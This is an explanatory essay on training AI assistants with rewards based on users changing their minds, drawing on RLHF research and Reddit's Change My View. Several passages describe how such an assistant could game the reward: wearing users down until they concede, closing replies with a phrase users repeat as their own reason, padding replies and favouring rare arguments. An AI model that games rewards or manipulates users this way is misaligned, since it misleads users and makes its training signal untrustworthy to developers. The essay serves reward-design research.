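# Rewarding the reasons a user gives for changing their mind, rather than the concession

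## Why a user's concession is a weak reward, and three alternatives

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly by reward. A scoring procedure rates each reply, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from the user. If an assistant argues that a user is mistaken and the user answers "you're right", a developer could count that answer as a success and train on it.

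A concession is a user's statement that the assistant is right, or that their own view has changed, with no reason given. It is weak evidence of persuasion because it can take only two words and people concede for reasons unrelated to being persuaded. A developer who wanted better evidence could ask users why their view changed, score whether their reasons match the arguments the assistant presented, or measure whether their confidence in connected claims also changed. Researchers have built and tested parts of these methods, mostly for other purposes. No developer appears to have published an account of training a deployed assistant on any of them, so claims about what that training would produce are inferences from this earlier work.

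### How a user's words become a reward

Reinforcement learning runs in a loop: the system observes a situation, takes an action, receives a reward, and adjusts its way of choosing actions so as to collect more reward next time. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as the simplest case. A chat assistant is harder, because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. Developers instead show people pairs of replies, record which one they prefer, and train a second model, the reward model, to turn those preferences into a score. They then tune the assistant to maximise

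average of R(x, y) − β × (drift from the starting model)

where x is the user's prompt, y the reply, R the score, and β a dial that sets how heavily the assistant pays for drifting away from the model it started as.

Most preference data comes from hired annotators, but it can also come from users' own messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.51% of the messages, the user was trying again and said or implied what had gone wrong. Only 1.25% were praise. The researchers had a model rewrite the criticised reply to address the complaint, then trained on both versions, with the rewrite as the better answer.

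*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a more direct method. It compares the probability the model assigns to each word of its own reply with and without the user's next message in its context, and uses the difference as the training signal. In the worked example, a user asks for YES or NO, the assistant answers with a full sentence, and the user complains. The method doesn't require a complaint, though, and would work equally well if the user's next message were "you're right".

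Some researchers reward persuasion itself. *ToMAP* (2025) rewards its persuader model for shifting a simulated listener's attitude. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a reward model selects the reply it predicts will be most persuasive from among at least 12 candidates at each turn.

Each of these numbers is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the developer cannot measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes scoring as compression, in which a scorer reduces many features of a reply to one number, so quite different behaviours get the same score. The paper's example is a valid proof and a fabricated argument that earn equal marks. Likewise, a persuaded user and a bored one who both type "you're right" produce the same score.

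A reward's tie to an irrelevant feature does little harm until a model is optimised against it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example. A model answers a prompt in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The true acceptability of the answers is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward gives 60% of its weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third answer, so the answers score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before training, this reward looks sensible because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third is rare. If the developer trains hard on it, the model shifts towards the third answer, and average acceptability falls from about 0.74 towards 0.4.

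Concessions can play the same role as the irrelevant feature. In everyday conversations they probably accompany good arguments more often than not, but that may not hold once an assistant is trained to win them. This is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting because the model really does get better at what the score measures, but the score never quite matched what the developer wanted. Below, "gaming" means raising a score in this way without producing what the score is meant to measure. The evidence on whether models learn to game user feedback comes later.

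### What "you're right" can mean

A user who concedes may have been persuaded, but they may also concede out of politeness, since agreeing is often the courteous way to close a subject between people. They may be tired, and after eight long replies conceding is less work than reading a ninth. Or they may have come for help with a spreadsheet and want the argument to be over. Measurements of how often users concede to a chatbot for these reasons are hard to find, so the case for them rests on common experience of arguments with other people.

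Deference is better documented. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found users who treated the assistant as an authority over them, with phrases such as "you know better than me". Severe cases of the harms they studied were rare, occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They do not treat deference as bad in itself, and a deferring user may be sincere. But such a user would have conceded to a bad argument as readily as to a good one, so rewarding the concession would not favour good arguments. Approval ratings would not catch this either. In the study's feedback data, conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up ratings more often than usual.

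Approval can even reward the wrong behavior. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) manually examined prompts that had led to praise in two large chat logs and found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused.

Even a candid yes or no leaves out how far a user's belief moved. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 people mark their belief in a claim on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and mark it again. The slider could not be left at 50. The researchers counted a belief switch when someone crossed to the other side, and separately measured belief shift, the distance moved towards or away from the AI's position. Someone who goes from 80 to 55 has shifted 25 points without switching, while someone who goes from 52 to 48 has switched with a shift of only 4. Highly confident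 responses tended to shift beliefs but reversed fewer stances, so rewarding switches might produce an assistant that talks differently from one rewarded for shifts.

The closest published system to a concession reward shows a similar split. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to persuade a simulated listener, itself a language model with a hidden psychological profile. The persuader receives +3 if the listener accepts, +1 if it accepts conditionally, −1 if it stays undecided and −3 if it rejects the proposal, plus an adjustment from a judge model that grades the persuader's strategy. After each turn, the researchers also ask a throwaway copy of the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is more open to the proposal than before. They subtract the probability of no from the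 probability of yes, average the result over the questions, and add half the change since the previous turn to the persuader's reward.

With a moderate weight on this belief term, 52.5% of the 120 test conversations ended in full acceptance, compared with 35.8% without it. With double the weight, the listener's measured belief was just as high at the end, around +0.67 on a scale from −1 to +1, but only 30.0% of conversations ended in acceptance. This suggests that, at least in simulation, a listener's belief can change without the listener conceding.

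The opposite case, in which someone concedes without changing their mind, matters more here, but the set-up leaves little room for it. The listener's instructions allow it to accept only when it has no meaningful concern left, and they give it a separate way to end a stalled conversation. A human who has had enough has no such option, and saying "You're right" is one of the few ways to end the conversation.

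### Three alternatives

The concession c is 1 if the user says the assistant is right or that their view has changed, and 0 otherwise. The plain reward is R = c.

**Asking why.** Let r be whatever the user writes when asked why their view changed or stayed the same. The simplest reward based on r is c if the user writes anything and zero if r is blank. A concession is then rewarded only if the user also writes something, which the developer can read. However, any sentence is enough to earn the reward, whether or not it explains the user's view.

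**Score the match.** A is the set of arguments the assistant presented, and the reason-match score M(r, A) measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the stated reason r matches something in A. Another section covers how a program could compute this score. The developer can set the reward to c × M(r, A), which requires both a concession and a matching reason, or to M(r, A) alone, which ignores whether the user changed their mind. Lambert expects reinforcement learning to exploit a smooth reward more readily than a bare comparison between two replies, and M is much smoother than a yes or no, so both options carry this risk.

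**Measure related propositions.** A related proposition is a claim other than the one under discussion, whose probability should move, or should stay put, if the user took in the argument. For each such claim j, the user gives a probability before the conversation and again afterwards, and Δpⱼ is the difference. The developer writes down in advance which claims should rise, which should fall and which should not budge. A simple score is then

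S = (average movement in the expected direction, over claims that should move) − (average size of movement, over claims that should stay put)

The subtraction is meant to correct for agreeable users who nudge every slider. Spillover is this kind of movement on claims the conversation never discussed.

S still relies on what users report, and a change in confidence can be sincere without being an improvement. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about number triples ("all even") with help from a chatbot. When the chatbot offered random triples that fitted the rule, 29.5% of people found it, compared with 5.9% under the chatbot's default behaviour. The default behaviour also inflated people's confidence about as much as deliberately sycophantic prompting did. A reward for rising confidence would have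 favoured the default behaviour, even though fewer people found the rule with it.

### Four users and a bicycle lane

In this hypothetical example, four users are each 80% confident that protected bicycle lanes hurt shops. The assistant disagrees and gives each of them the same three arguments: (1) most customers arrive on foot, (2) sales held up on comparable streets, and (3) parking can move to side streets.

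Ruth finds argument 1 convincing. She had assumed that most customers drive, and she writes that if they mostly walk, losing the parking spaces out front matters much less than she thought.

Owen wants to get on with his day. He types "fine, you're right" and, when asked why, "you made some good points".

Pilar also concedes. When asked for her reason, she repeats the line that ended the assistant's last message: "So what matters to a shop is footfall, and footfall doesn't need parking." This is a coached rationale, a reason the assistant put into words and the user then reports as their own.

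Hamid does not concede. He grants that people walk to cafés, but the shops on his street sell tiles and garden machinery, and their customers come in vans. He adds that the comparable streets in argument 2 sound like café streets.

The developer tracks three related propositions. Ratings for "A café would lose a large share of its customers if the parking outside it went" should fall if users have absorbed argument 1. Ratings for "Wider pavements help the shops on a street" should rise. Ratings for "Bicycle lanes reduce injuries to cyclists" should stay the same, because none of the arguments bears on it. Ruth lowers her rating of the café claim by 30 points and raises her rating of the pavement claim by 20, which gives S = 25. Owen and Pilar move no sliders. Hamid moves 5 points in the expected direction on both the café and pavement claims, and nobody changes their rating of the injuries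 claim.

| Reward | Ruth (persuaded) | Owen (wants to leave) | Pilar (repeats the line) | Hamid (unconvinced, good reason) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c, if any reason given | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c × M | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| M | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| S (points) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Asking for a reason but accepting any answer leaves every reward unchanged. The match score handles Owen's case, but it ranks Pilar above Ruth, because Pilar's sentence, which the assistant wrote, matches the assistant's arguments better than the paraphrase Ruth wrote after thinking about them. Only S correctly separates the two, and it would stop doing so if the assistant also mentioned, even in passing, what a reasonable person should think about cafés and pavements.

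### Why a refusal can deserve credit

Hamid listened, understood, and had local knowledge that the assistant lacked. His response would score zero under c × M. The reward scheme that Liu and colleagues used for their persuader would treat it as a rejection and score it −3. Owen's "fine, you're right" would receive the full +3 under that scheme if the system took it at face value.

This matters because it affects what the assistant is rewarded for doing next. If the assistant keeps pressing Hamid until he gives up and answers exactly as Owen did, the reward for Hamid's conversation under c × M rises from 0 to 0.1, and the average over the four users rises from 0.5 to 0.525. Under M alone, the reward for his conversation falls from 0.8 to 0.1, and the average falls from 0.7 to 0.525. In general, the average under c × M is the share of users who concede multiplied by the average match among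 them, so an extra concession never lowers it, however poor the match. Under M, an assistant that wears a user down loses the reward for the reason that user would otherwise have given.

The assistant may also be wrong. The sales figures in argument 2 may have come from streets nothing like Hamid's, in which case his refusal was the right outcome and c × M would train against it. On many subjects, nobody can determine who is right. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), which tracks people's beliefs through a dialogue, notes that its largely subjective propositions have no correct answer to reward. Rewarding change on such questions rewards the assistant for moving people in whichever direction it happened to argue, whereas M alone does not depend on the direction.

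M rewards the assistant for being understood but adds nothing when its argument succeeds, so a developer who wants an assistant to correct real errors will object to it. They could add a bonus b for concessions and make the reward M × (1 + b × c). With these numbers, wearing Hamid down until he sounds like Owen would increase the reward only if b were greater than 7, so a modest bonus seems unlikely to encourage that. The bonus doesn't solve the problem in Pilar's case, because talking Hamid into repeating a supplied line would raise the reward for his conversation from 0.8 to 1.0 even with no bonus.

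A harder problem is that the best reasons for refusing often come from outside A. The assistant never mentioned vans, so Hamid's 0.8 assumes a matcher that counts a reply to an argument as a match. A stricter matcher that looks only for restatements might give him 0.2 and end up rewarding agreement again. But a looser one might score "I just don't believe that most customers walk" as highly as Hamid's answer, because it addresses argument 1 directly, even though it gives no reason for rejecting it. M can credit a user for engaging with the assistant's arguments, but telling a good refusal from a bad one requires judging the reason itself.

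## Change My View: a forum that requires an explanation with every changed view

Since 2013, users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView have been expected to give reasons when they concede an argument. Kal Turnbull founded the forum when he was 18, according to Boing Boing's *Change My View* (2018). It is a long-running example of the first alternative to rewarding concessions, which is to ask people why their view changed. Researchers have studied large numbers of the answers.

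### How a delta works

A user, known as the original poster, posts a view. *ChangeMyView Through Concessions* (Musi, Ghosh and Muresan, 2018) lists the forum's rules at the time. Posters must hold the view themselves, be open to changing it, explain their reasoning in at least 500 characters, and be ready to start answering replies within three hours. Other users then argue against the view, and any direct reply to the post must challenge part of it or ask a clarifying question.

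If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta (∆, the mathematical symbol for change). *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) quotes the forum's requirement that each delta come with "an explanation as to why and how" the view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the delta and adds it to the replier's total on a public leaderboard. Even a small change qualifies. Other users can also award deltas, but nobody can award one to the original poster.

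Original posters rarely give deltas. In the sociopolitical threads covered by *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022), they gave deltas to 38,165 of 3,690,687 comments, or about one in 97. They replied to another 504,550 without giving one.

An early version of *DeltaBot* scanned the forum for specific tokens that mark an award. One of the forum's moderators, commenting on Econlib's *change my view* (2015), wrote that the bot rejects a delta unless it comes with a minimum amount of explanation, which the moderator thought was 200 characters. The minimum may have been lower at times, since one explanation in the research data discussed below has only about 170 characters.

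Neither check can detect sarcasm. A user could write "Wow, you have completely transformed my understanding of the universe", pad it to the required length and add a delta, and the comment would pass both. Musi and colleagues list no rule about sarcastic deltas or requests for deltas. Moderators presumably handled both; according to the 2015 comment, they remove many things at their own discretion. It's unclear how consistently they would judge a thin or insincere explanation. Even rudeness is hard to judge. In *Venire* (2024), six Reddit moderators tried out a panel system by applying the forum's rule against rudeness to real reported comments, and all six called for a panel when they were unsure.

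As a reward, then, the delta is close to "c, if any reason given", with a minimum length added.

### What 36,000 explanations contain

Atkinson, Srinivasan and Tan (2019), in *What Gets Echoed?*, collected about 36,000 of these explanations. They downloaded the forum's posts and comments from January 2013 to January 2019. They then built triples of an original post, a comment that won a delta from the poster, and the poster's explanation. They dropped any triple with a deleted part and left out everything else the two people had written to each other. On average, the posts were 299 words long, the winning comments 218 and the explanations 80.

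The researchers measured how much of an explanation repeats what came before it. They reduced words to their stems, so that "purpose" and "purposes" count as the same word, and checked whether each word in the explanation had already appeared in the post or the winning comment. On average, 59.8% had. For comparison, 39.0% of the words in winning comments had already appeared in the post. The gap remained when they excluded quoted passages and when they excluded very common words such as "the" and "have".

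This comparison favours the explanations, which can match words from two texts averaging 517 words in total, while a winning comment can match only the post. Some of the gap would probably exist even if posters had barely looked at the comment. The 59.8% also includes words that posters took from their own posts. It is more useful to compare the words found in only one of the two texts. Of the words found only in the comment, 13.5% reappeared in the explanation, compared with 8.6% of those found only in the post. This suggests that posters borrowed from the comment in particular, although posts are longer, so a short explanation can repeat only a smaller share of their words.

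Posters were most likely to repeat very common or very rare words. They also favoured words that appeared in both the post and the comment, and words that came late in either text. The researchers suggest that commenters may put their strongest points last. Posters tended to repeat grammatical subjects and objects from their own post, but not those from the comment.

These patterns leave most of the choice unexplained. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which words a poster would repeat, and scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. The best classifier scored under 0.3 on content words, compared with 0.116 for random guessing. Nouns were the easiest content words to predict and adjectives the hardest.

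### One explanation, word by word

In the paper's opening example, a poster thinks most hit artists are bad musicians because their songs are repetitive, their lyrics are generic, and most of them don't write their own material. The winning comment argues that appreciating music is a skill of recognising patterns, and that younger listeners need simpler ones. It ends by arguing that people use music for different things, so a song that suits a party isn't bad just because it doesn't work on headphones.

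In the explanation, the poster admits they had "never really looked at it as music serving different purposes" and accepts that pop serves one of those purposes. The poster adds that an artist doesn't necessarily have to write the song, but says "I appreciate it when they do".

The paper prints shortened versions of the post and the comment. Matching the explanation against those gives the following:

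| Words in the explanation | Where they appeared before | What the match indicates |
|---|---|---|
| music, song | Post and comment | The subject of the thread |
| artist, write | Post | The poster's own earlier complaint |
| purpose, serving, different, pop | Comment | The argument the poster credits |
| appreciate | Comment, as "appreciation" | Nothing, since the poster is praising artists who write their own songs |

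The third row shows which argument the poster picked out, which a bare delta would not. The commenter made at least two, and the poster mentioned the one about purposes but not the one about patterns. The second row is harder to interpret because the poster concedes a point about songwriting, but the printed part of the comment doesn't mention songwriting. Perhaps an omitted paragraph does, or the poster worked it out alone. The word count includes "artist" and "write" in either case.

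One crude reason-match score is the share of words in the stated reason that also appear in the assistant's arguments. In the bicycle-lane example, this score too would rank Pilar's copied sentence above Ruth's paraphrase. Counting only words that the assistant introduced would remove matches like "artist" and "write", but it would keep "appreciate" and still rank Pilar first. The next section covers better methods, which compare meanings.

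### What repetition can establish

A poster who writes about "music serving different purposes" has almost certainly read the comment, or at least the end of it. The comment may still not have changed the poster's view, as some of the explanations in Atkinson and colleagues' appendix show.

One poster had argued for a flat tax. A commenter replied with six questions, such as how a person on low pay can afford an education and how a higher rate harms a millionaire. The poster's explanation is a numbered list of six answers, nearly all defending the original view. In the fourth, the poster asks, in effect, whether losing money isn't harm enough. The poster ends the list by saying that, if anything, the minimum wage should go up, and then awards a delta. The explanation refers to every point in the comment and uses many of the same words, but it reads as a rebuttal.

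In another thread, about abortion, more than half of the explanation is pasted from the winning comment. A measure of word overlap would give the pasted part a perfect score. The useful part comes afterwards, where the poster writes that they may have framed the debate too narrowly by assuming the other side objected to ending a life, when it objected to murder.

People also repeat the words of arguments they reject. The 39.0% figure is an example, because it measures how much commenters reuse the wording of a post they are arguing against. The study doesn't report how often posters repeat words from comments that fail to persuade them, which is the most important comparison here. The half a million answered comments without a delta could provide this comparison. If posters repeat words from those comments just as much, word overlap measures engagement and is only weak evidence of persuasion.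 It might still suit a developer who wants to reward M alone and give Hamid credit for his refusal, but it would not help one who wants to verify concessions.

Even a sincere and specific explanation is the poster's own account of why their view changed. Atkinson and colleagues say they study "self-described reasons for persuasion", which they distinguish from the factors that drive it, and they leave open how far people construct such explanations at random. The actual cause could be an earlier reply from the same commenter, which the triples leave out, or someone else's comment. Tan and colleagues found that posters who gave at least one delta gave 1.5 on average, so more than one commenter can be credited with the same change of view. A later section covers experiments in which people sincerely give reasons that cannot have been the cause.

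Many explanations may not be specific. Atkinson and colleagues also trained a neural network to write explanations from a post and its winning comment. In one printed example, it wrote "That's a good point. I hadn't thought about it that way", followed by thanks for the changed view. That reply would fit under almost any comment on the forum. The network learned from real explanations, so this wording is probably common among them.

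### What people do after giving a delta

If a delta marks a real change of mind, people who give one might behave differently afterwards. In *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues (2023) looked for such a difference among people who had posted a social or political view on the forum, comparing 13,871 who gave a delta with 15,026 who did not. They checked which of 51 social and political forums on Reddit each person commented in during the year before the post and the year after. They counted someone who commented in a forum only before the post as having left it, and someone who commented only afterwards as having joined.

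Overall, people who gave deltas were no more likely to join or leave forums than people who did not. Seven forums, most of them satirical, were exceptions. People who gave deltas were more likely both to join and to leave six of these. The seventh was r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, which people were roughly 20% more likely to leave, but not to join, after giving a delta. The researchers think this may be because Reddit restricted and eventually banned the forum.

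Posting a view seemed to matter more than conceding. People who posted on Change My View had about 1.5 times the odds of later changing forums as similar users of r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum. The text of a post also predicted which forums a delta-giver would join or leave nearly as well as the person's past activity did. But the researchers tested this only on people who had given deltas, so the result may just mean that people who write about a subject tend to move between forums on that subject.

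The study is observational, and forum membership is a distant proxy for belief. Someone who changes their mind about one argument for a flat tax can go on reading the same political forums. The overall null result is therefore weak evidence that deltas don't reflect real changes of view, but it also gives a developer little reason to treat a delta as a lasting change. The researchers sorted people only by whether they gave a delta, not by what their explanations contained, so they couldn't test whether people who wrote specific explanations changed more than people who wrote formulaic ones, which a developer would want to know.

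### When the persuader is a trained model

The people who win deltas are volunteers who get little in return beyond a place on the leaderboard. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView* compared the forum's top persuaders with equally active users who persuaded fewer people. The top persuaders were more likely to cite outside evidence and use moral reasoning, wrote longer comments, and went back and forth with the poster more. A volunteer who notices that length helps still has to write the extra paragraphs, while a model can produce them in almost no time. Training a model on deltas would make it more likely to repeat whatever came before one, including padding and persistence.

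Boing Boing's *Reddit's wonderful "Change My View" forum launches its own independent website* (2019) reported that Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, had trained comment-ranking tools on the forum's data. A tool that ranks comments by their chance of winning a delta could serve as a reward model with few changes.

A developer could also use a language model instead of a human to judge replies. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model read a post and a reply, predict whether the reply would earn a delta, and justify the prediction. If a developer used this as a reward, the explanation would be the model's guess about why a stranger might change their mind. The prompt is also stricter than the forum, since it requires a total shift or a "substantial adjustment" of the original stance.

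Deltas are informative in large part because of the forum's setting, which a private chat lacks. Posters on Change My View ask people to argue with them and write down the reasons for their view beforehand. They also explain publicly what changed their mind, so a commenter who made a different argument can object. Someone using an assistant for a spreadsheet hasn't asked for a debate and hears arguments only from the assistant.

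Consent is a further difference. Researchers in Zurich ran a field experiment on the forum with language models as the persuaders. Ho (2025) reported that an ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules, although its assessments were only recommendations. A developer who trains an assistant on its users' changes of mind would also have to decide what to tell them.

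The forum also doesn't score what an explanation contains. If a developer scored it by word overlap, Atkinson and colleagues' findings would suggest several ways for a model to raise the score:

- It could borrow the user's own vocabulary, because people tend to repeat words that appear on both sides.
- It could write at greater length, which gives the user's words more to match.
- It could save a distinctive phrase for the end, where people are more likely to pick it up. The line that Pilar repeated was in that position.

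These patterns come from forum volunteers, who had no such score to raise and little reason to try any of them, because a delta is worth one point whatever the explanation contains. The patterns may therefore not carry over to a model that uses them deliberately. Reinforcement learning would automatically test whether they do.

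## Scoring automatically whether stated reasons match the arguments presented

A better scorer would compare the meaning of the user's reason with the assistant's arguments, rather than count the words they share. Nobody seems to have published one for this exact purpose, but researchers have built most of the parts in work on summarising debates, grading peer reviews and modelling persuasive dialogue.

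### Building the scorer

The scorer first needs a list of the distinct arguments in the transcript, which a language model can draw up from the assistant's messages. The closest research field is key point analysis, which condenses a large set of opinions into a few key points and counts how many people made each one. For *From Arguments to Key Points* (Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues, 2020), a professional debater wrote up to seven key points for each side of 28 topics without seeing the arguments that members of the public had contributed. The key points still covered 72.5% of those arguments.

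Choosing the right level of detail for such a list is hard. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, asked annotators to cut the lists in a later version of this data set to the fewest points that kept every distinct idea, and the annotators kept only about half of the points. On compulsory child vaccination, for example, they merged "protect others" and "prevent virus/disease spreading" into "saves lives". When a list is too detailed, one reason matches three arguments. An entry that is too broad, such as "businesses adapt", matches almost anything a user might write about shops, and an assistant could exploit this by putting one broad claim into every reply.

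Next, the scorer splits the user's answer into separate reasons. Hamid gives two: his street's customers come in vans, and the comparable streets sound like café streets. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) did something similar with persuasive dialogues in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*. They used a language model to turn each message from the person being persuaded into short statements of belief for or against the proposal, which human annotators then corrected. Under their rules, "This sounds interesting" counts as a positive belief about the proposal. A reason scorer would have to be stricter, or Owen's "you made some good points" would count as a reason.

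In the third step, a judge takes each pairing of a reason with an argument (six for Hamid) and decides whether the reason restates the argument, applies it to the user's own case, contradicts it, or is unrelated to it. The annotators in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond* (2020) used a simpler rule, under which a key point matches a comment if it "captures the gist" of the comment or if something in the comment directly supports it. That rule covers restating and probably applying, but it has no category for a reasoned objection. Bar-Haim and colleagues point out that their task resembles textual entailment, in which a system decides whether one text follows from another. Entailment systems commonly have a separate label for contradiction, which would suit Hamid's case.

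The judge's decision must also be turned into a number. Bar-Haim and colleagues showed each argument to eight annotators and recorded the share who matched it to a given key point. A developer could run a model several times, record the share of runs that find a match, and multiply that share by a weight for the type of match. Suppose 80% of runs find that Hamid's reasons answer arguments 1 and 2. Each reason scores 0.8 if contradicting an argument counts as much as restating it, and 0.2 if it counts a quarter as much. These are the lenient and strict scores that Hamid received in the original example.

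The last step combines the pairs. Jo, Poddar and colleagues (2018), in *Attentive Interaction Model*, compared every sentence of a Change My View post with every sentence of a reply. For each of the poster's sentences they kept the strongest interactions, then took a weighted sum. They trained the model to predict deltas, but a reason scorer can have the same structure. If s(i, j) is the score for reason i and argument j, then

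mᵢ = the largest s(i, j) over all the arguments j

M = the average of mᵢ over all the user's reasons

Taking the largest value lets users get a full score without mentioning every argument. Because the score is also an average, an unrelated reason lowers it, which will affect users who come up with their own reasons.

### How closely the matching methods agree with people

The score depends mostly on the third step. Word overlap and embedding similarity both take less computation than asking a language model to judge each pair. For embedding similarity, a model converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

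Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, compared several methods of scoring reviews, using about 180 that students had written of one another's project proposals. An instructor had graded each review A, B or C. Most methods scored a review by comparing it with other reviews of the same proposal, while GPT-4o graded it against a rubric. The researchers calculated how well each method's ranking agreed with the instructor's grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

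| Method | What it measures | Rank correlation with the grades |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Short word sequences in common | 0.02 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest word sequence in common | −0.24 |
| BERTScore | Embedding similarity | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o with a rubric | Understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness | 0.54 |
| GEM | How far one review helps a model predict another | 0.43 |
| GEM-S | The same, beyond what a short synopsis already predicts | 0.48 |

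The instructor was grading quality, and a good review may share few words with the others. The poor results for word overlap therefore suggest that it is a poor guide to whether a text has substance, at least in one class of students. It would still easily catch a user who repeats the assistant. Embeddings have done better elsewhere. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) found that embedding similarity separated faithful summaries of medical papers from degraded ones quite well, though not as well as their own method, described below.

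Key-point matching is the task closest to scoring reasons, but the published figures mostly measure how well people agree. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. Bar-Haim and colleagues' annotators had a moderate kappa of about 0.5 with one another, and their combined labels reached 0.82 with an expert's on a sample of 100 arguments. Combining several people's judgements can therefore give fairly good labels even though a single judgement is unreliable.

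The 0.82 was measured after the researchers had removed the hard pairs. They labelled a pair as a match if at least 60% of annotators said so and as a non-match if at most 15% did, and they dropped everything in between. The *Overview of the 2021 Key Point Analysis Shared Task* (2021) describes the same thresholds. For nearly 23% of the arguments, annotators reached no clear majority, either for a key point or for "none". One such argument was that homeschooling lets parents with fringe views push their agenda on their children. Annotators were split between "Homeschools cannot be regulated/standardized" and "Parents are not qualified as teachers". A developer can't throw out a user's answer because it falls between two arguments, so a matcher that does well on the cleaned data would probably do worse in use.

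Shi and Cocarascu also had new annotators check the later data set's labels. They confirmed 68.3% of the matches. They confirmed 85.7% when Qwen3-235B, a language model with no special training for the task, wrote its own key points and assigned arguments to them. The model had an advantage because it could write key points to suit the arguments. The check was also small, with one annotator for each of three topics, and it counted wrong matches but not missed ones. In a separate check of arguments on one topic that the original labels had left unmatched, the annotators agreed only 33.6% of the time that no key point fitted. If a scorer also misses valid matches, it will give no credit to many users who did respond to an argument.

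When a language model scores reasons with a rubric, it is safer to ask which argument a reason responds to, and which words show it, than to ask whether the reason is convincing. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a language model judging persuasiveness agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, but pairs of humans agreed with each other only 56% of the time. Scores for how convincing a reason is would be subject to the same disagreement. Without more specific questions, the judge may also fall back on general impressions. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) analysed the explanations that one model gave for its ratings of debate speeches, and some of the recurring points were as vague as "Overall, the speech is a coherent opening".

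Models can estimate only roughly from a transcript how far a user's belief moved, so these estimates are a weak substitute for matching reasons to arguments. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested such estimates with 1,035 people who rated a belief before and after chatting with an assistant. The models' estimates correlated with the actual shifts at only about 0.3 to 0.5, and some models consistently overestimated or underestimated them. Prompts designed to detect manipulative tactics didn't track the size of the shift at all.

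### Subtracting the match with other transcripts

A fifth user in the bicycle-lane example, Greta, concedes and explains, "I suppose shops can do fine after a bicycle lane goes in." This is close to argument 2, that sales held up on comparable streets, so it scores 0.82. But Greta could have written the same sentence without reading the assistant's arguments, because almost any conversation in which an assistant defends bicycle lanes will include something similar.

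To correct for this, the developer scores her reason against other transcripts on the same topic and subtracts the average:

corrected match = match with the user's own transcript − average match with other transcripts

If Greta's reason averages 0.60 against the other transcripts, subtracting that average from its score against her own transcript leaves 0.22. Owen's reason, "you made some good points", scores 0.1 against every transcript, including his own, so he gets zero.

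Atkinson and colleagues ran a similar check on the tendency to repeat very common and very rare words. The tendency disappeared when they compared a post with another post chosen at random. Transcripts on the same topic are a stricter test than random ones, because they also contain the words and ideas common to the topic.

The correction depends heavily on which other transcripts the developer uses. Suppose Ruth's reason scores 0.9 against any transcript that contains argument 1, that most customers arrive on foot, and 0.1 against any that doesn't. If a share q of the comparison transcripts contains the argument, the average is 0.1 + 0.8q, and her corrected match is

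0.9 − (0.1 + 0.8q) = 0.8 × (1 − q)

When q is a quarter, Ruth keeps 0.60. But the assistant gave Owen, Pilar and Hamid the same three arguments it gave Ruth. If the developer compared her reason only with their transcripts, q would be 1 and she would get nothing, even though the argument changed her mind.

This creates a bad incentive. An assistant that found the best argument about bicycle lanes and used it with everyone would drive its reward towards zero, while one that gave each user a different odd argument would keep a high score. A developer could avoid this by taking the comparison transcripts from a fixed collection that the assistant being trained didn't write, so that repeating a good argument wouldn't raise the average. Even a good argument would still earn less than a rare one if it was already common in the collection.

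### Removing reasons the user already had

A user's stated reason can also match one of the assistant's arguments because the user believed it all along. To catch this, the developer asks users for their reasons before the conversation, as Change My View does by requiring a post. The scorer then deletes any later reason that restates an earlier one.

Suppose Greta wrote beforehand that some streets do fine after a bicycle lane goes in, but that hers wouldn't. Her later reason restates the first half, so the scorer deletes it and she ends with zero. Hamid had already mentioned the vans, so he loses that reason too, but he keeps his point about the café streets because it is new.

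The table shows both corrections. Hamid's figures assume that, against other transcripts, his reason about vans scores 0.3 on average and his reason about café streets scores 0.5, which is higher because more of those transcripts contain argument 2.

| User | Match with own transcript | Average match with others | After the first correction | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
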